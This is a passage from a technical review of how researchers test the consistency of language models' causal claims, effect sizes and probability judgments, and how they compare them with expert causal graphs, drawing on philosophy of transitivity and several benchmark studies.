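The experiment on language models used seven indicators for 179 countries: population density, literacy, daily income, access to sanitation, smoking, happiness and life expectancy. It queried each of ten models about all 21 pairs ten times, which gave 100 statement graphs. The two indicators in each pair appeared in random order.

Only one of the 100 graphs scored zero, and it was complete, meaning every pair of variables was connected. In a complete graph, the second and third conditions can't fail unless there is a cycle, so the test reduces to the previous section's test for cycles. Passing is still meaningful, since choosing the direction of each connection by coin toss would avoid cycles among seven variables only once in 416 tries. But this model answered all the questions in one conversation, which makes cycles easier to avoid.

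Other low scores came from very dense graphs. Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, was the only one whose confounding claims never broke the third condition, and its graphs were complete or nearly complete in every run.

Jahn and Janzing therefore also looked only at graphs with at most two thirds of the possible connections. The best of these scored 4. It had 11 ordinary and 14 double-headed arrows, or 60% of the 42 that the answer format allows. Confounding claims can't conflict on their own, so deleting all 11 ordinary arrows would have made the list consistent. This graph's exact score therefore couldn't have been worse than 11, which makes the 4 less impressive than it seems on its own.

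A Claude model produced that graph, but it isn't clear which one. Jahn and Janzing list Claude Opus 4.5, with its full identifier, among the models they tested, but they credit the graph to Claude Opus 4.6 in both their discussion and the caption. Either version number could be the mistake. The released code may not settle the question, since *Reproduction bundle*, an anonymous attempt to repeat the work, reports that the language-model pipeline and data are missing from it.

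Within the filtered set, more capable models tended to have lower scores. This is encouraging, but the sample is only ten models, and the filter removed more graphs for some models than for others, so some averages cover fewer than ten graphs. Gemma 3 27B must have had few graphs left, if any. Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and the trend may not hold for them.

### Passing by claiming everything, or nothing

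The problem of dense graphs was already known from an earlier version of the idea. In *Self-Compatibility*, Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023) tested causal discovery programs by running them on overlapping sets of variables. Suppose a program receives X, Y and a third variable, and then X, Y and a different third variable. If it draws X → Y the first time and Y → X the second, we can tell that at least one graph is wrong without knowing the true one. In their example, the conflict persists even with unlimited data, because the data violate an assumption the program relies on.

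Faller and colleagues also describe a program whose graphs agree on every subset of variables, whatever the data. It sorts the variables by some simple statistic, draws an arrow from each variable to every later one, and marks every pair as confounded. A language model could do the same with the seven indicators in alphabetical order and get a perfect score of zero.

An empty graph also passes, as does a graph with confounding between every pair of variables and no causal effects. The two-thirds cap excludes dense graphs but not empty ones.

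Jahn and Janzing accept that compatibility should never be the only measure and recommend also considering how informative the claims are. A claim that an effect is unconfounded is more specific, and easier to refute, than one that allows for confounding. As with cycles, the score should also be compared with the scores of random graphs that have the same number of arrows of each kind. A score of 4 would be close to worthless if random graphs with 11 ordinary and 14 double-headed arrows averaged 5, but good if they averaged 10.

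Faller and colleagues point out that a conflict between graphs discredits the program that produced them, not any one graph, since the program might have been right about the full set of variables and wrong about a subset. Likewise, a high score is a reason to distrust a language model's claims about these indicators as a group, even though most of the claims may be true.

### How the prompt can create violations

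To stop models from marking everything as confounded, Jahn and Janzing told them to declare confounding only if the causal effect couldn't explain most of the correlation. But the third condition counts any confounding, so the conditions don't quite match the prompt.

Suppose the standardized effects are −0.3 for exercise on weight, 0.4 for weight on diabetes risk, and −0.2 for exercise on diabetes risk other than through weight. The correlation between weight and diabetes is then 0.4 + (−0.3)(−0.2) = 0.46. Exercise, as a common cause, contributes 0.06 of this, or 13%. A model that follows the instruction should answer that weight and diabetes are not confounded, which is an error under the third condition.

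The effect on the score can be large. In the earlier example of seven variables in perfect order, the program reported 15 edits because no confounding was declared. If all the confounding in that system were weak, a model that had only true beliefs and followed the instruction exactly would get the same score.

The question about effects has a similar threshold, since models were told to answer yes only if an intervention would "significantly change" the other variable. If A changes B by 0.4 standard deviations, B changes C by 0.4, and A affects C only through B, then A changes C by 0.16. A model that counts only changes above 0.2 as significant will say that A affects B and B affects C, but that A does not affect C. Each answer is correct, but together they violate the second condition.

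Cycles are the exception, because a stricter threshold only removes arrows, and removing arrows can't create a cycle. The deletions in the first step are therefore the part of the score that best reflects the model rather than the prompt. Jahn and Janzing break the average scores down by step, so readers can look at that part separately.

If the questions covered any effect and any confounding, however small, a well-informed model's answers would produce an almost complete graph, because nearly everything about a country affects nearly everything else a little. The test would again amount to looking for cycles. Yes-or-no questions therefore either use a threshold, which creates false alarms, or almost always get a yes. Asking for the size of each effect avoids this problem, and Jahn and Janzing have a separate score for such answers.

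### Whether a cause of a cause is a cause

Even without thresholds, the second condition assumes that causation is transitive, meaning that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. Jahn and Janzing acknowledge that their score relies on faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't cancel exactly.

*Of Humean Bondage* (Hitchcock, 2003) discusses the standard example of opposing effects, birth control pills. The pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can itself cause clots. If the two effects were equally large, pills would have no overall effect on clotting, even though pills affect pregnancy and pregnancy affects clotting.

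Effects are very unlikely to cancel exactly by chance, as the first section explained, but some systems cancel them by design. When it gets colder outside, a thermostat turns up the heating, which warms the room, so the weather barely affects the temperature inside. The body regulates its temperature in much the same way. A model that describes such a system correctly will break the second condition. If the question is about "significant" effects, even rough cancellation is enough to break it.

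Philosophers have argued about transitivity for decades, mostly with examples of single events. Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses two of the best known. The first comes from Michael McDermott. A right-handed terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he uses his left hand, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to press the detonator with his left hand, and pressing it with his left hand caused the explosion, but few people would agree that the bite caused the explosion.

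The second example appeared in an early draft of Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it and ducks, and the boulder passes over his head. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive, but the boulder surely didn't cause him to survive.

Hitchcock accepts both as counterexamples. On his account, one event causes another if at least one route between them is active. He tests a route by fixing every variable on the other routes at its actual value, changing the supposed cause, and checking whether the effect changes. The dog's bite has only one route to the explosion, and it is inactive because the bomb explodes with or without the bite. The boulder has two routes to the hiker's survival, since it threatens him directly and also makes him duck. If he ducks anyway, removing the boulder makes no difference to his survival, and if there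 is no boulder and he doesn't duck, he still survives, so neither route is active.

The same test explains why people do see causation when a trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands ready to shoot if the trainee loses his nerve. The victim would have died either way, so the death doesn't depend on the trainee's shot. But if we hold fixed the fact that the supervisor didn't shoot, the death does depend on it, so the route from the shot to the death is active and the shot was a cause.

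The main defender of transitivity was David Lewis, who defined causation as a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis thought that people go wrong about the boulder because they confuse what boulders generally do with what this one did. Boulders tend to kill hikers, but this one caused the hiker to survive by making him duck.

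Other replies deny that the examples contain a real chain. In Douglas Ehring's example, Jones throws potassium salts into a fire, the flame turns purple, and the flame ignites something nearby, but the salts didn't cause the ignition. L. A. Paul replies that the salts caused the flame's colour, while the flame's contact with the material caused the ignition, so the two claims share no middle link. Cei Maslen makes a similar point using contrasts. The salts made the flame purple instead of yellow, but the ignition depended on there being a flame instead of none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this kind of reply doesn't work for the boulder example. *Transitivity and proportionality in causation* (McDonnell, 2018) offers a new mismatch example that also resists the usual reply.

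Hall argues that there are two concepts of causation, production and dependence, and that only production is transitive. Beckers and Vennekens write in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation* that most current theories in Lewis's tradition reject transitivity, though it remains appealing. Hall's distinction is the part of this debate most relevant to testing language models. A total effect concerns what would change under an intervention, which is a kind of dependence, so the intuition that production is transitive doesn't support the second condition.

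### Which counterexamples affect general claims

Jahn and Janzing's questions concern variables such as literacy and income, not single events, and the examples fare differently when restated in terms of variables.

The boulder example poses little problem for the second condition, because real hikers sometimes fail to duck. If they always ducked in time, falling boulders wouldn't affect survival, and the two routes would cancel as they do with a thermostat. But if nine out of ten hikers duck and the tenth is killed, a boulder lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 90%. Boulders then affect ducking, ducking affects survival, and boulders affect survival. The last effect has the opposite sign to the chain through ducking, but the condition only requires an arrow from boulders to survival, of either sign.

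In the assassin example, a model can correctly answer both that the trainee's shot caused the death and that the victim's survival didn't depend on whether the trainee fired. A researcher who mixed questions about what caused a particular event with questions about whether one variable affects another would mistake such answers for contradictions.

The dog bite is more troublesome, because the problem remains even when variables replace yes-or-no claims. Let one variable record which hand presses the button, with the values right, left and neither. The bite affects this variable, and the variable affects whether the bomb explodes, since the bomb doesn't explode if neither hand presses. Yet the bite has no effect on the explosion, because it only changes which hand presses the button, and the bomb explodes either way. There is only one causal path from the bite to the explosion, so the lack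 of effect can't come from paths cancelling out.

Broad variables can cause the same problem, as "body weight" did in the first section, and some of the seven country indicators are broad. Average income can rise because the rich earn more or because the poor do, and gains for the poor probably raise life expectancy far more. A policy that raises only the incomes of the rich could therefore raise average income without affecting life expectancy, even though income affects life expectancy in general.

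The remedy is to split the middle variable, as Paul suggested for the flame. If one variable records which hand the terrorist uses and another records whether he presses the button at all, the bite affects only the first and the explosion depends only on the second, so no chain connects them. Splitting average income into the incomes of the rich and the poor would likewise remove the chain in the policy example.

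When a model's claims break the second condition, a researcher can therefore check for explanations other than inconsistency before counting an error. In new conversations, the researcher could ask the model whether the first variable has any effect on the last, however small, whether it also has an opposing effect by another route, and whether the change it makes to the middle variable is the kind that affects the last. The researcher should ask the same questions about chains where experts agree that the effect carries through, because if the model's answers provide such explanations just as often for those chains, they don't account for the violations.

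## Whether claimed effect sizes and probabilities fit together

Asking for the size of each effect avoids the thresholds that yes-or-no questions need, but it also changes what counts as a conflict.

### Every ordered list fits one model

Jahn and Janzing asked for total effects in standardized units, so an effect of 0.4 means that raising the cause by one standard deviation raises the other variable by 0.4 standard deviations. Suppose a language model gives −0.3 for exercise on weight, 0.4 for weight on diabetes risk and 0 for exercise on diabetes risk. The chain through weight contributes −0.3 × 0.4 = −0.12, so the total can be 0 only if the direct effect of exercise on diabetes risk is +0.12. The three claims therefore fit exactly one linear causal model, in which the direct effect of exercise cancels its effect through weight.

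Jahn and Janzing prove that the same is true of any number of variables, provided that all effects are linear and run forwards in a single ordering. Let *A* be a table of the claimed total effects, with the variables in causal order, ones on the diagonal and zeros above it. The direct effects are then

Γ = I − A⁻¹

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Any correlation that these effects leave unexplained counts as hidden confounding, so the model also matches the data perfectly. Effect sizes that respect one ordering therefore never strictly contradict each other. What remains open is whether the single model they fit is plausible.

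### A test of plausibility

Jahn and Janzing judge plausibility by how much hidden confounding the model needs. If the model has only weight and diabetes as variables, exercise is a hidden common cause and adds correlation that the effect of weight doesn't explain. Including exercise in the model explains that correlation. They postulate that a model of all the variables shouldn't need more confounding than the separate models of each pair.

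For each pair, let *r* be the correlation minus the claimed total effect, and let *b* be the correlation that common causes on the list would produce. The pairwise model leaves *r* unexplained, and the larger model leaves *r* − *b*. The compatibility score adds up the difference between their squares over all pairs:

score = sum of [*r*² − (*r* − *b*)²]

A negative score means that the claims violate the postulate.

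In the exercise example, suppose the true direct effects are those from the last section (−0.3 for exercise on weight, 0.4 for weight on diabetes and −0.2 for exercise on diabetes) and there is no hidden confounding. The correlation between weight and diabetes is 0.46, so *r* is 0.06. If the model correctly claims a total effect of −0.32 for exercise on diabetes, *b* is also 0.06 and the score is 0.0036. If it claims 0 instead, the direct effect becomes +0.12, *b* becomes −0.036 and the score falls to −0.0056.

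The score detects the false claim only indirectly. The claim's most obvious problem is that it leaves the correlation of −0.32 between exercise and diabetes without a causal explanation. But neither the pairwise model nor the larger model explains that correlation, so it cancels out of the score.

### Three effects of 0.5

Jahn and Janzing illustrate a violation with three variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, in which every correlation is 0.5 and every claimed total effect is also 0.5. Each claim looks fine by itself, because the effect explains the whole correlation and leaves no confounding. Together they don't work so well:

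1. The chain from X₁ through X₂ to X₃ carries an effect of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The total effect of X₁ on X₃ is 0.5, so the direct effect must be the other 0.25.
2. X₁ is now a common cause of X₂ and X₃. This path adds 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 to the correlation between them.
3. Together with the claimed effect of X₂ on X₃, the correlation should be 0.625. It is only 0.5, so hidden confounding of −0.125 must cancel the excess.
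4. The pairwise models need no confounding and the larger model needs −0.125, so the score is 0 − (−0.125)² ≈ −0.0156.

The claimed effects are too strong to be true together unless hidden confounding happens to cancel part of them. If the claimed effect of X₂ on X₃ were only one third, the common cause would add exactly the missing sixth of the correlation. The larger model would then need no hidden confounding, and the score would be (1/6)², or about 0.028.

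But claims with a positive score can still be false. Because all three correlations are equal, the score would be 0.028 under any of the six possible orderings of the variables, and at most one of those orderings can be right. Jahn and Janzing therefore treat a positive score as inconclusive and only a negative score as evidence of error.

Their argument for the postulate is partly mathematical. If direct effects average zero and are independent of each other and of the hidden confounding, the expected score of the true claims is positive, though a true list can occasionally score below zero. In simulations, most lists of true claims scored above zero, and the share scoring above zero fell as the researchers added errors. The score separated good lists from bad ones better when there were more variables and arrows.

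### Random numbers that beat language models

Jahn and Janzing applied the score to the ten models and seven country indicators from their yes-or-no test, with 15 runs per model. The models gave effect sizes only in an order they had already chosen, so cycles were impossible and the score measures only how well the sizes fit together. Stronger models tended to score higher, but many of the models averaged below zero, while a baseline of random numbers scored above zero.

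The random effects came from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance as the language models' answers. Losing to random numbers sounds damning, but random numbers have an advantage here. With three variables and random effects of standard deviation *s*, the average score works out to

*s*⁴(1 − 3*s*²)

which doesn't depend on the correlations at all. If *s* is 0.3, the average is about 0.006, whatever the data. A list that claims no effects anywhere scores exactly 0, which would also beat many of the language models. Neither list contains any knowledge about countries. The positive baseline therefore shows that scoring above zero is no great achievement, and also that a model scoring below the baseline doesn't necessarily know less than a random number generator.

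One possible reason for the negative scores is that models copied the correlations in the prompt as their effect sizes. Doing so would leave no pairwise confounding, so the score could never be above zero. In the country data, the correlation is 0.37 between literacy and income, 0.53 between literacy and happiness, and 0.75 between income and happiness. Copying these gives a score of about −0.009. The prompt told the models not to assume away confounding, and stronger models may have been better at following this instruction. Comparing each model's answers with the table of correlations would test whether models copied them.

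A better baseline would shuffle each model's own effect sizes among the pairs. This would keep their average size and mix of signs while randomizing which pair each effect is assigned to. If a model scored no higher than this baseline, its estimates of which effects are large would have added nothing to its score.

### The same link in different surroundings

A claimed effect can also change when it shouldn't. The strength of the link from C to B doesn't depend on what caused C, as in the chain A → C → B, or on what else C causes, as in the common-cause structure A ← C → B. In *Chain Versus Common Cause*, Keshmirian, Willig and colleagues tested whether people and three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Aleph Alpha's Luminous) rated the same link equally in both structures and by itself. One scenario was about whether more loan defaults lead to more inflation. In the chain version, high interest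 rates caused the defaults.

On a 100-point scale, the models rated the link an average of 67.6 in the chain, 64.9 with a common cause and 55.1 alone. People also rated the link highest in the chain, 8.7 points higher than with a common cause and 7.5 points higher than alone.

Keshmirian and colleagues describe the models' bias as similar to the human one, but the patterns differ. People rated the link alone and the common cause about the same, while the models' ratings depended most on whether a third variable was mentioned. GPT-4 also rated the chain and the common cause identically at temperature zero, and a difference appeared only at higher temperatures. The question was how likely it was that defaults "lead to" inflation, so a fuller story may have made the claim more believable without changing the size of the effect.

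A model's claimed effect size can also conflict with probabilities it has just read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave models lists of patients in which recovery was equally common with and without a treatment. For example, 40 of 100 patients might recover with a pill and 40 of 100 without it. Such data give no reason to think that the treatment works, but GPT-4o mini rated its effectiveness at 76 out of 100 on average over 1,000 lists. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, but it answered zero only about a fifth of the time.

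These models are from 2024, and Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have tended to avoid the end of the scale. Asking for the two recovery rates and the effect in separate conversations would show whether a model miscounted the patients or counted them correctly and still claimed an effect.

### Rules that probabilities must obey

Unlike ordered effect sizes, probabilities can strictly contradict each other. For any events A and B, coherent probabilities must satisfy these rules, among others:

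- P(A) + P(not A) = 1
- P(A and B) is no greater than P(A)
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0
- P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) used identities like the last three to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2. The models estimated probabilities for 24 pairs of events, 12 about English weather and 12 about politics and society, such as whether Greece would leave the EU by 2025. They gave a separate estimate for each event and each combination, and the researchers added and subtracted these estimates.

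None of the models was fully coherent. Identities with equal numbers of plus and minus terms came out close to zero, those with one extra plus term came out above zero, and those with two extra were further off. Human answers show the same pattern.

A pull towards 50% would explain it. Suppose a model starts with coherent probabilities but moves each one a fifth of the way towards 50% before answering, so that 90% becomes 82% and 0% becomes 10%. Each answer is then 0.8 times the original probability plus 0.1. The extra 0.1s cancel in the third rule on the list but leave an error of 0.1 in the fourth and 0.2 in the fifth. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that models, like people, answer as if they had drawn a few imaginary samples and combined them with a prior guess. With eight samples and a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely, this moves answers exactly one fifth of the way towards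 50%.

The larger models had smaller errors. But a small error on a single rule can be misleading, because a model that answered 50% to every question would satisfy the third rule perfectly while missing the fourth by 0.5 and the fifth by 1.

Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, as can consistent causal claims, but Zhu and Griffiths point out that incoherent probabilities can always be improved. If someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 60% chance of tails, changing both to 50% reduces the total squared error from 0.52 to 0.50, whichever way the coin lands.

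### Newer models

GPT-5 did much better on the simplest rule, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked it how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states in the 2020 presidential election. Its probabilities followed the rule almost exactly, while people's often didn't. GPT-5 still sometimes rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them, but never as more likely than both.

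How coherent a model's probabilities appear also depends on how researchers obtain them. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports how far the probabilities of a statement and its negation were from adding up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights, the gap averaged 0.122 when researchers used the probabilities it wrote out and 0.293 when they used the likelihood of the first word of its answer. Researchers who call a model's beliefs incoherent should therefore say which method they used.

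Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, extracted probabilities from the numbers that represent a text inside the model. These were more coherent than the probabilities the models stated, partly because the extraction method enforced rules of probability. The extracted probabilities were also close to the true ones, which the rules alone don't guarantee.

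The most demanding recent test uses the law of total probability:

P(X) = sum over all *z* of P(*z*) × P(X given *z*)

In *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026), seven current models estimated each part of this equation in a separate conversation. In one item, three sources reported on whether a textile plant would close, and the model had to judge from past reports whether one source was careful. The correct probability that it was careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the source is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall chance of closing is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%.

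GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the law. Their direct answers differed from the sums computed from their other answers by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging over several wordings wouldn't remove them. For each model, the least coherent answers were two to five times as far from the truth as the most coherent ones, so a large gap between the direct answer and the sum is a useful warning sign when nobody knows the right answer.

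A few items were causal questions about what would happen if every battery were charged slowly, given counts of batteries by production line, charging speed and capacity after 500 cycles. In one item, batteries from the older line lasted better and were mostly charged slowly, so slow charging looked more effective than it was. Of the slow-charged batteries, 67% kept their capacity, but if every battery had been charged slowly, 60.5% would have.

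All but two direct answers matched the model's own calculation from the parts. The exceptions, one from DeepSeek V4-Pro and one from GLM 5.3, were both on this item. Each model got all the parts right but gave the observed rate as its direct answer, mistaking a correlation for an effect. There were only five causal items, and the prompts stated every count and named the confounder. The result shows that current models can do this calculation, but it doesn't show that their own beliefs about real causes would follow the same rule.

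### Explaining away

Causal structure puts further limits on probabilities. In a simple case, two independent causes have a common effect. For example, the psychologists Rehder and Waldmann taught people that high urbanization and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. If a society has high mobility, either cause could be responsible. Learning that the society is highly urbanized then makes low interest in religion less likely, because urbanization already accounts for the mobility, a pattern called explaining away.

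Before a reasoner knows about the effect, however, learning about one cause shouldn't change their estimate of the other, because the causes are independent. A reasoner who thinks urbanized societies are also likely to be less religious has added a link that isn't in the story.

The right amount of explaining away depends on the strength of the causes. A common formula gives the probability of the effect when *k* of the two causes are present:

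P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *m*)ᵏ

Here *m* is the strength of each cause, and *b* is the chance that the effect occurs for reasons the story doesn't mention. If each cause is present half the time, the formula gives these results:

| Assumption | *b* | *m* | Chance of the first cause, given the effect but not the second cause | Chance of the first cause, given the effect and the second cause | Explaining away |
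|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Strong causes | 0.1 | 0.8 | 89% | 54% | 35 points |
| Weak causes, many others unmentioned | 0.3 | 0.5 | 68% | 56% | 12 points |

Older models varied a lot on such stories. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away, judging one cause less likely when the other was present, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro judged it more likely. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) tested a larger set of models and found explaining away in 27 of 30, but eight violated the independence of the causes when they answered without first reasoning step by step.

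*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) makes the fullest comparison, between more than 20 models and 48 students from Rehder and Waldmann's experiment. Models and students answered the same 11 kinds of question about two causes and one effect, set in stories about society, weather and the economy. The models also answered versions with meaningless names, with irrelevant text and with an instruction to reason step by step.

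Most models explained away far more than people, who did so by only about 10 points. The human figure is somewhat uncertain, because Dettki's 2025 paper gives it as zero. People also treated the two causes as related, while most models treated them as independent. Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave nearly the same pattern of answers under all eight combinations of conditions.

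Dettki and colleagues also fitted the formula above to each set of answers and subtracted *b* from *m*. A result of 1 means the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. Most models scored higher than people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. They treated the story as a strict rule, while people allowed for causes it didn't mention.

### Whether rule-like answers are more coherent

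Following a strict rule doesn't by itself make answers more coherent. All three rows of the table obey the laws of probability, and the last row, with weak causes and many unmentioned ones, gives about as much explaining away as people showed. The stories didn't specify how strong the causes were, so there was no correct amount of explaining away. The prompts also didn't specify whether to ignore other causes, and someone who assumes that social mobility has causes besides urbanization and religion is surely right about the real world.

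Independence is a fairer test, because the stories specified it and it doesn't depend on *b* or *m*. On this test, most models were more coherent than people.

The other evidence is how well a single causal model fits all of a language model's answers. Dettki and colleagues fitted the formula to the answers to 10 of the 11 questions and used it to predict the answer to the remaining one. It predicted several models' answers about as well as people's, or better, and step-by-step reasoning generally improved the predictions. But they measured fit by the share of variation in the answers that the predictions explain. This favours anyone who gives extreme answers, because those answers vary more and an error of the same number of points is a smaller share of the variation.

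In the 2025 comparison of four language models, the best-fitting causal model predicted people's answers slightly better than GPT-4o's, with an average error of 11.5 points against 12.0. Yet the correlation between answers and predictions was higher for GPT-4o, at 0.88 against 0.78. This may partly reflect the wider range of GPT-4o's average answers, which covered the full 100 points while people's covered only 66. People also answered with a slider that started at 50, which may have kept their answers near the middle.

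A stricter test would use each model's own estimates instead of fitting *b* and *m*. Suppose a model's estimates are that each cause is present half the time, and that the effect occurs in 30% of cases with neither cause and 65% of cases with only one. By Bayes' rule, if the effect is present and the second cause is absent, the probability of the first cause must be 0.65/(0.65 + 0.30), or 68%. An answer of 100% would contradict the model's other estimates. The 11 questions already cover all these quantities, so researchers could run this check on the existing answers.

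## Comparison with expert causal knowledge

A model's causal claims can pass every consistency test and still be false, so researchers also compare them with outside knowledge, usually a published causal graph called a reference graph. Experts built most of these graphs.

### Scoring a statement graph

Suppose the reference graph is smoking → lung damage → respiratory disease, and two models produce these statement graphs:

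- Model A draws smoking → lung damage, lung damage → respiratory disease, and smoking → respiratory disease.
- Model B draws smoking → lung damage and respiratory disease → lung damage.

Precision is the share of the model's arrows that are also in the reference graph. Recall is the share of the reference graph's arrows that are also in the model's graph. Structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows someone would have to add, delete or reverse to turn one graph into the other. To count ordering errors, a researcher lists the variables so that all the model's arrows point down the list, then counts the reference arrows that point up.

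| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Recall | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Structural Hamming distance | 1 | 1 |
| Ordering errors | 0 | 1 |

Both models' graphs are one edit away from the reference graph, but Model B's error is more serious. In its graph the disease damages the lungs, while Model A's graph only adds a direct link from a cause to an indirect effect.

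Papers also compute the distance differently. Vashishtha and colleagues count a reversed arrow as one error, while *CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) counts it as two. To compare graphs of different sizes, Babakov and colleagues divide the distance by the number of reference arrows, while Kumar and colleagues divide it by the number of ordered pairs of variables. The two methods give very different scores for sparse graphs. Munin1, a graph for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, has 273 arrows among 34,410 ordered pairs. A perfect score is 0, but an empty graph would score 1.0 on Munin1 by the first method and 0.008 by the second. With one prompt, Llama 3.3 70B found only 0.4% of Munin1's arrows and scored 0.009 by the second method.

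### What a perfect expert would answer

Model A's graph is exactly what a perfect expert would produce if asked about the variables two at a time. Vashishtha and colleagues define such an expert as one who has the complete true graph and affirms an arrow from X to Y if the graph contains either that arrow or a chain from X to Y that avoids every other variable mentioned in the question.

As in the first section, the expert says there is an arrow from smoking to respiratory disease if the question mentions only those two variables, but says there is none if it also mentions lung damage. Only the second answer matches the reference graph.

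An expert who hears about isolated pairs therefore draws an arrow from each variable to everything it affects, directly or indirectly. The result is the transitive closure of the true graph, and the number of extra arrows is

sum over all variables of (variables it affects − variables it affects directly)

Smoking directly affects lung damage, which directly affects a third variable, so the expert's one extra arrow runs from smoking to that third variable. In another of their examples, pollution and smoking both cause lung cancer, which causes shortness of breath and a positive X-ray. That graph has four arrows, and the expert would add four more, for a precision of 50%. In a chain of ten variables, the expert would draw the nine real arrows and 36 extra ones, for a precision of 20%.

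The order is still correct, because every extra arrow runs from an earlier variable to a later one. When Vashishtha and colleagues generated six-variable graphs with no ordering errors, the graphs' distance from the true graph ranged from 0 to 14. They conclude that researchers should ask experts and language models for an order instead of a graph. If there are no hidden common causes, a correct order is enough to estimate effects from data, because adjusting for everything that comes before the supposed cause removes confounding.

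However, an order that puts smoking before respiratory disease doesn't indicate whether smoking affects the disease at all. A model that wrongly believed every variable affects every later one would make no ordering errors.

### Twelve models on six graphs

Kumar and colleagues published the largest comparison with reference graphs in August 2026, using the 2.5 million yes-or-no questions discussed earlier. They tested 12 models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. The five prompts gave the variables' names alone, names with definitions, definitions with an instruction to reason step by step, five worked examples, or worked examples with reasoning.

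Recall exceeded precision in 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph, so the models typically found a fair share of the published arrows and added many others. These are the averages for the five larger models:

| Reference graph | Variables | Arrows | Precision from random guessing | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaM (lung disease) | 7 | 8 | 19% | 61% | 83% |
| River Status (ecology) | 15 | 25 | 12% | 22% | 60% |
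| COVID (vaccine risks and benefits) | 20 | 26 | 6.8% | 41% | 55% |
| Coal Gasifier (industrial risk) | 39 | 39 | 2.6% | 6.9% | 51% |
| Hepar2 (liver disease) | 70 | 123 | 2.5% | 8.6% | 59% |
| Munin1 (nerves and muscles) | 186 | 273 | 0.8% | 1.8% | 48% |

Precision was two to six times chance level on every graph. It was low on the large graphs partly because so few of their variable pairs have an arrow. Obscure variables probably also lowered it. All of Munin1's variable names are codes, and the larger models did no better on it than the smaller ones. The COVID graph uses codes too, but its definitions describe familiar things, and the models did fairly well on it.

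Worked examples tended to raise recall without a comparable gain in precision. They may have encouraged the models to say yes, because the answer is yes for three of the five examples but only 1.2% of the real questions. Some pairs had no direct or indirect link in the direction asked about and no arrow in the other direction. For these pairs, the models confidently affirmed a link 9.5% of the time from names alone, 25.0% with worked examples, and 42.5% with examples and reasoning.

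### How much the perfect expert excuses

Kumar and colleagues sorted the false arrows by what the reference graph contains for the same two variables. The table compares the models with a perfect expert who is asked about each pair of variables alone, and with one who also sees the full list of variables.

| Pair in the question | Models' yes answers | Share of those with stated confidence of 80% or more | Perfect expert, pair alone | Perfect expert, full list |
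|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published arrow | about 51% | not reported | yes | yes |
| Indirect link | 40.0% | 80.8% | yes | no |
| Published arrow, reversed | 36.0% | 84.6% | no | no |
| Any other pair | 28.2% | 78.4% | no | no |

The 51% is calculated from the average recall on each graph. Munin1 supplied 83% of the questions, so these pooled rates mostly reflect that one graph, which has obscure names. But the models affirmed indirect links more often than other pairs on all six graphs, and affirmed reversed arrows more often than other pairs on five.

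The perfect-expert argument does excuse yes answers about indirect links, because the prompts leave out the other variables in the graph and the question is only whether A causes B. Four of the five prompts include the word "directly", but not in the yes-or-no question.

The argument also makes the low precision look less damning. The six graphs contain 494 arrows and about 2,700 indirect links, so a perfect expert answering these questions would have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 16%. We should therefore expect anyone who knows the subject and is asked about one pair at a time to have higher recall than precision.

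But indirect links account for only 64,568 of the 712,417 false arrows, or 9%. The models also answered no to 60% of the indirect links, where the perfect expert would always answer yes. Scoring the answers as claims about total effects would remove 64,568 errors but add 96,952. The models' answers therefore fit neither direct nor total effects well.

The argument doesn't apply to the reversed arrows. If lung damage causes respiratory disease and there is no feedback, then the disease doesn't cause the damage, directly or indirectly, whatever other variables are on the list. The models affirmed about 51% of the published arrows and 36% of the same arrows when reversed, a difference of only 15 percentage points. They were also more likely to affirm a reversed arrow than an arrow between other pairs. This suggests that they often recognised that two things were causally related but not which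 was the cause.

All of these models are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so the figures don't measure the leading models' error rates.

### Direction is easier than existence

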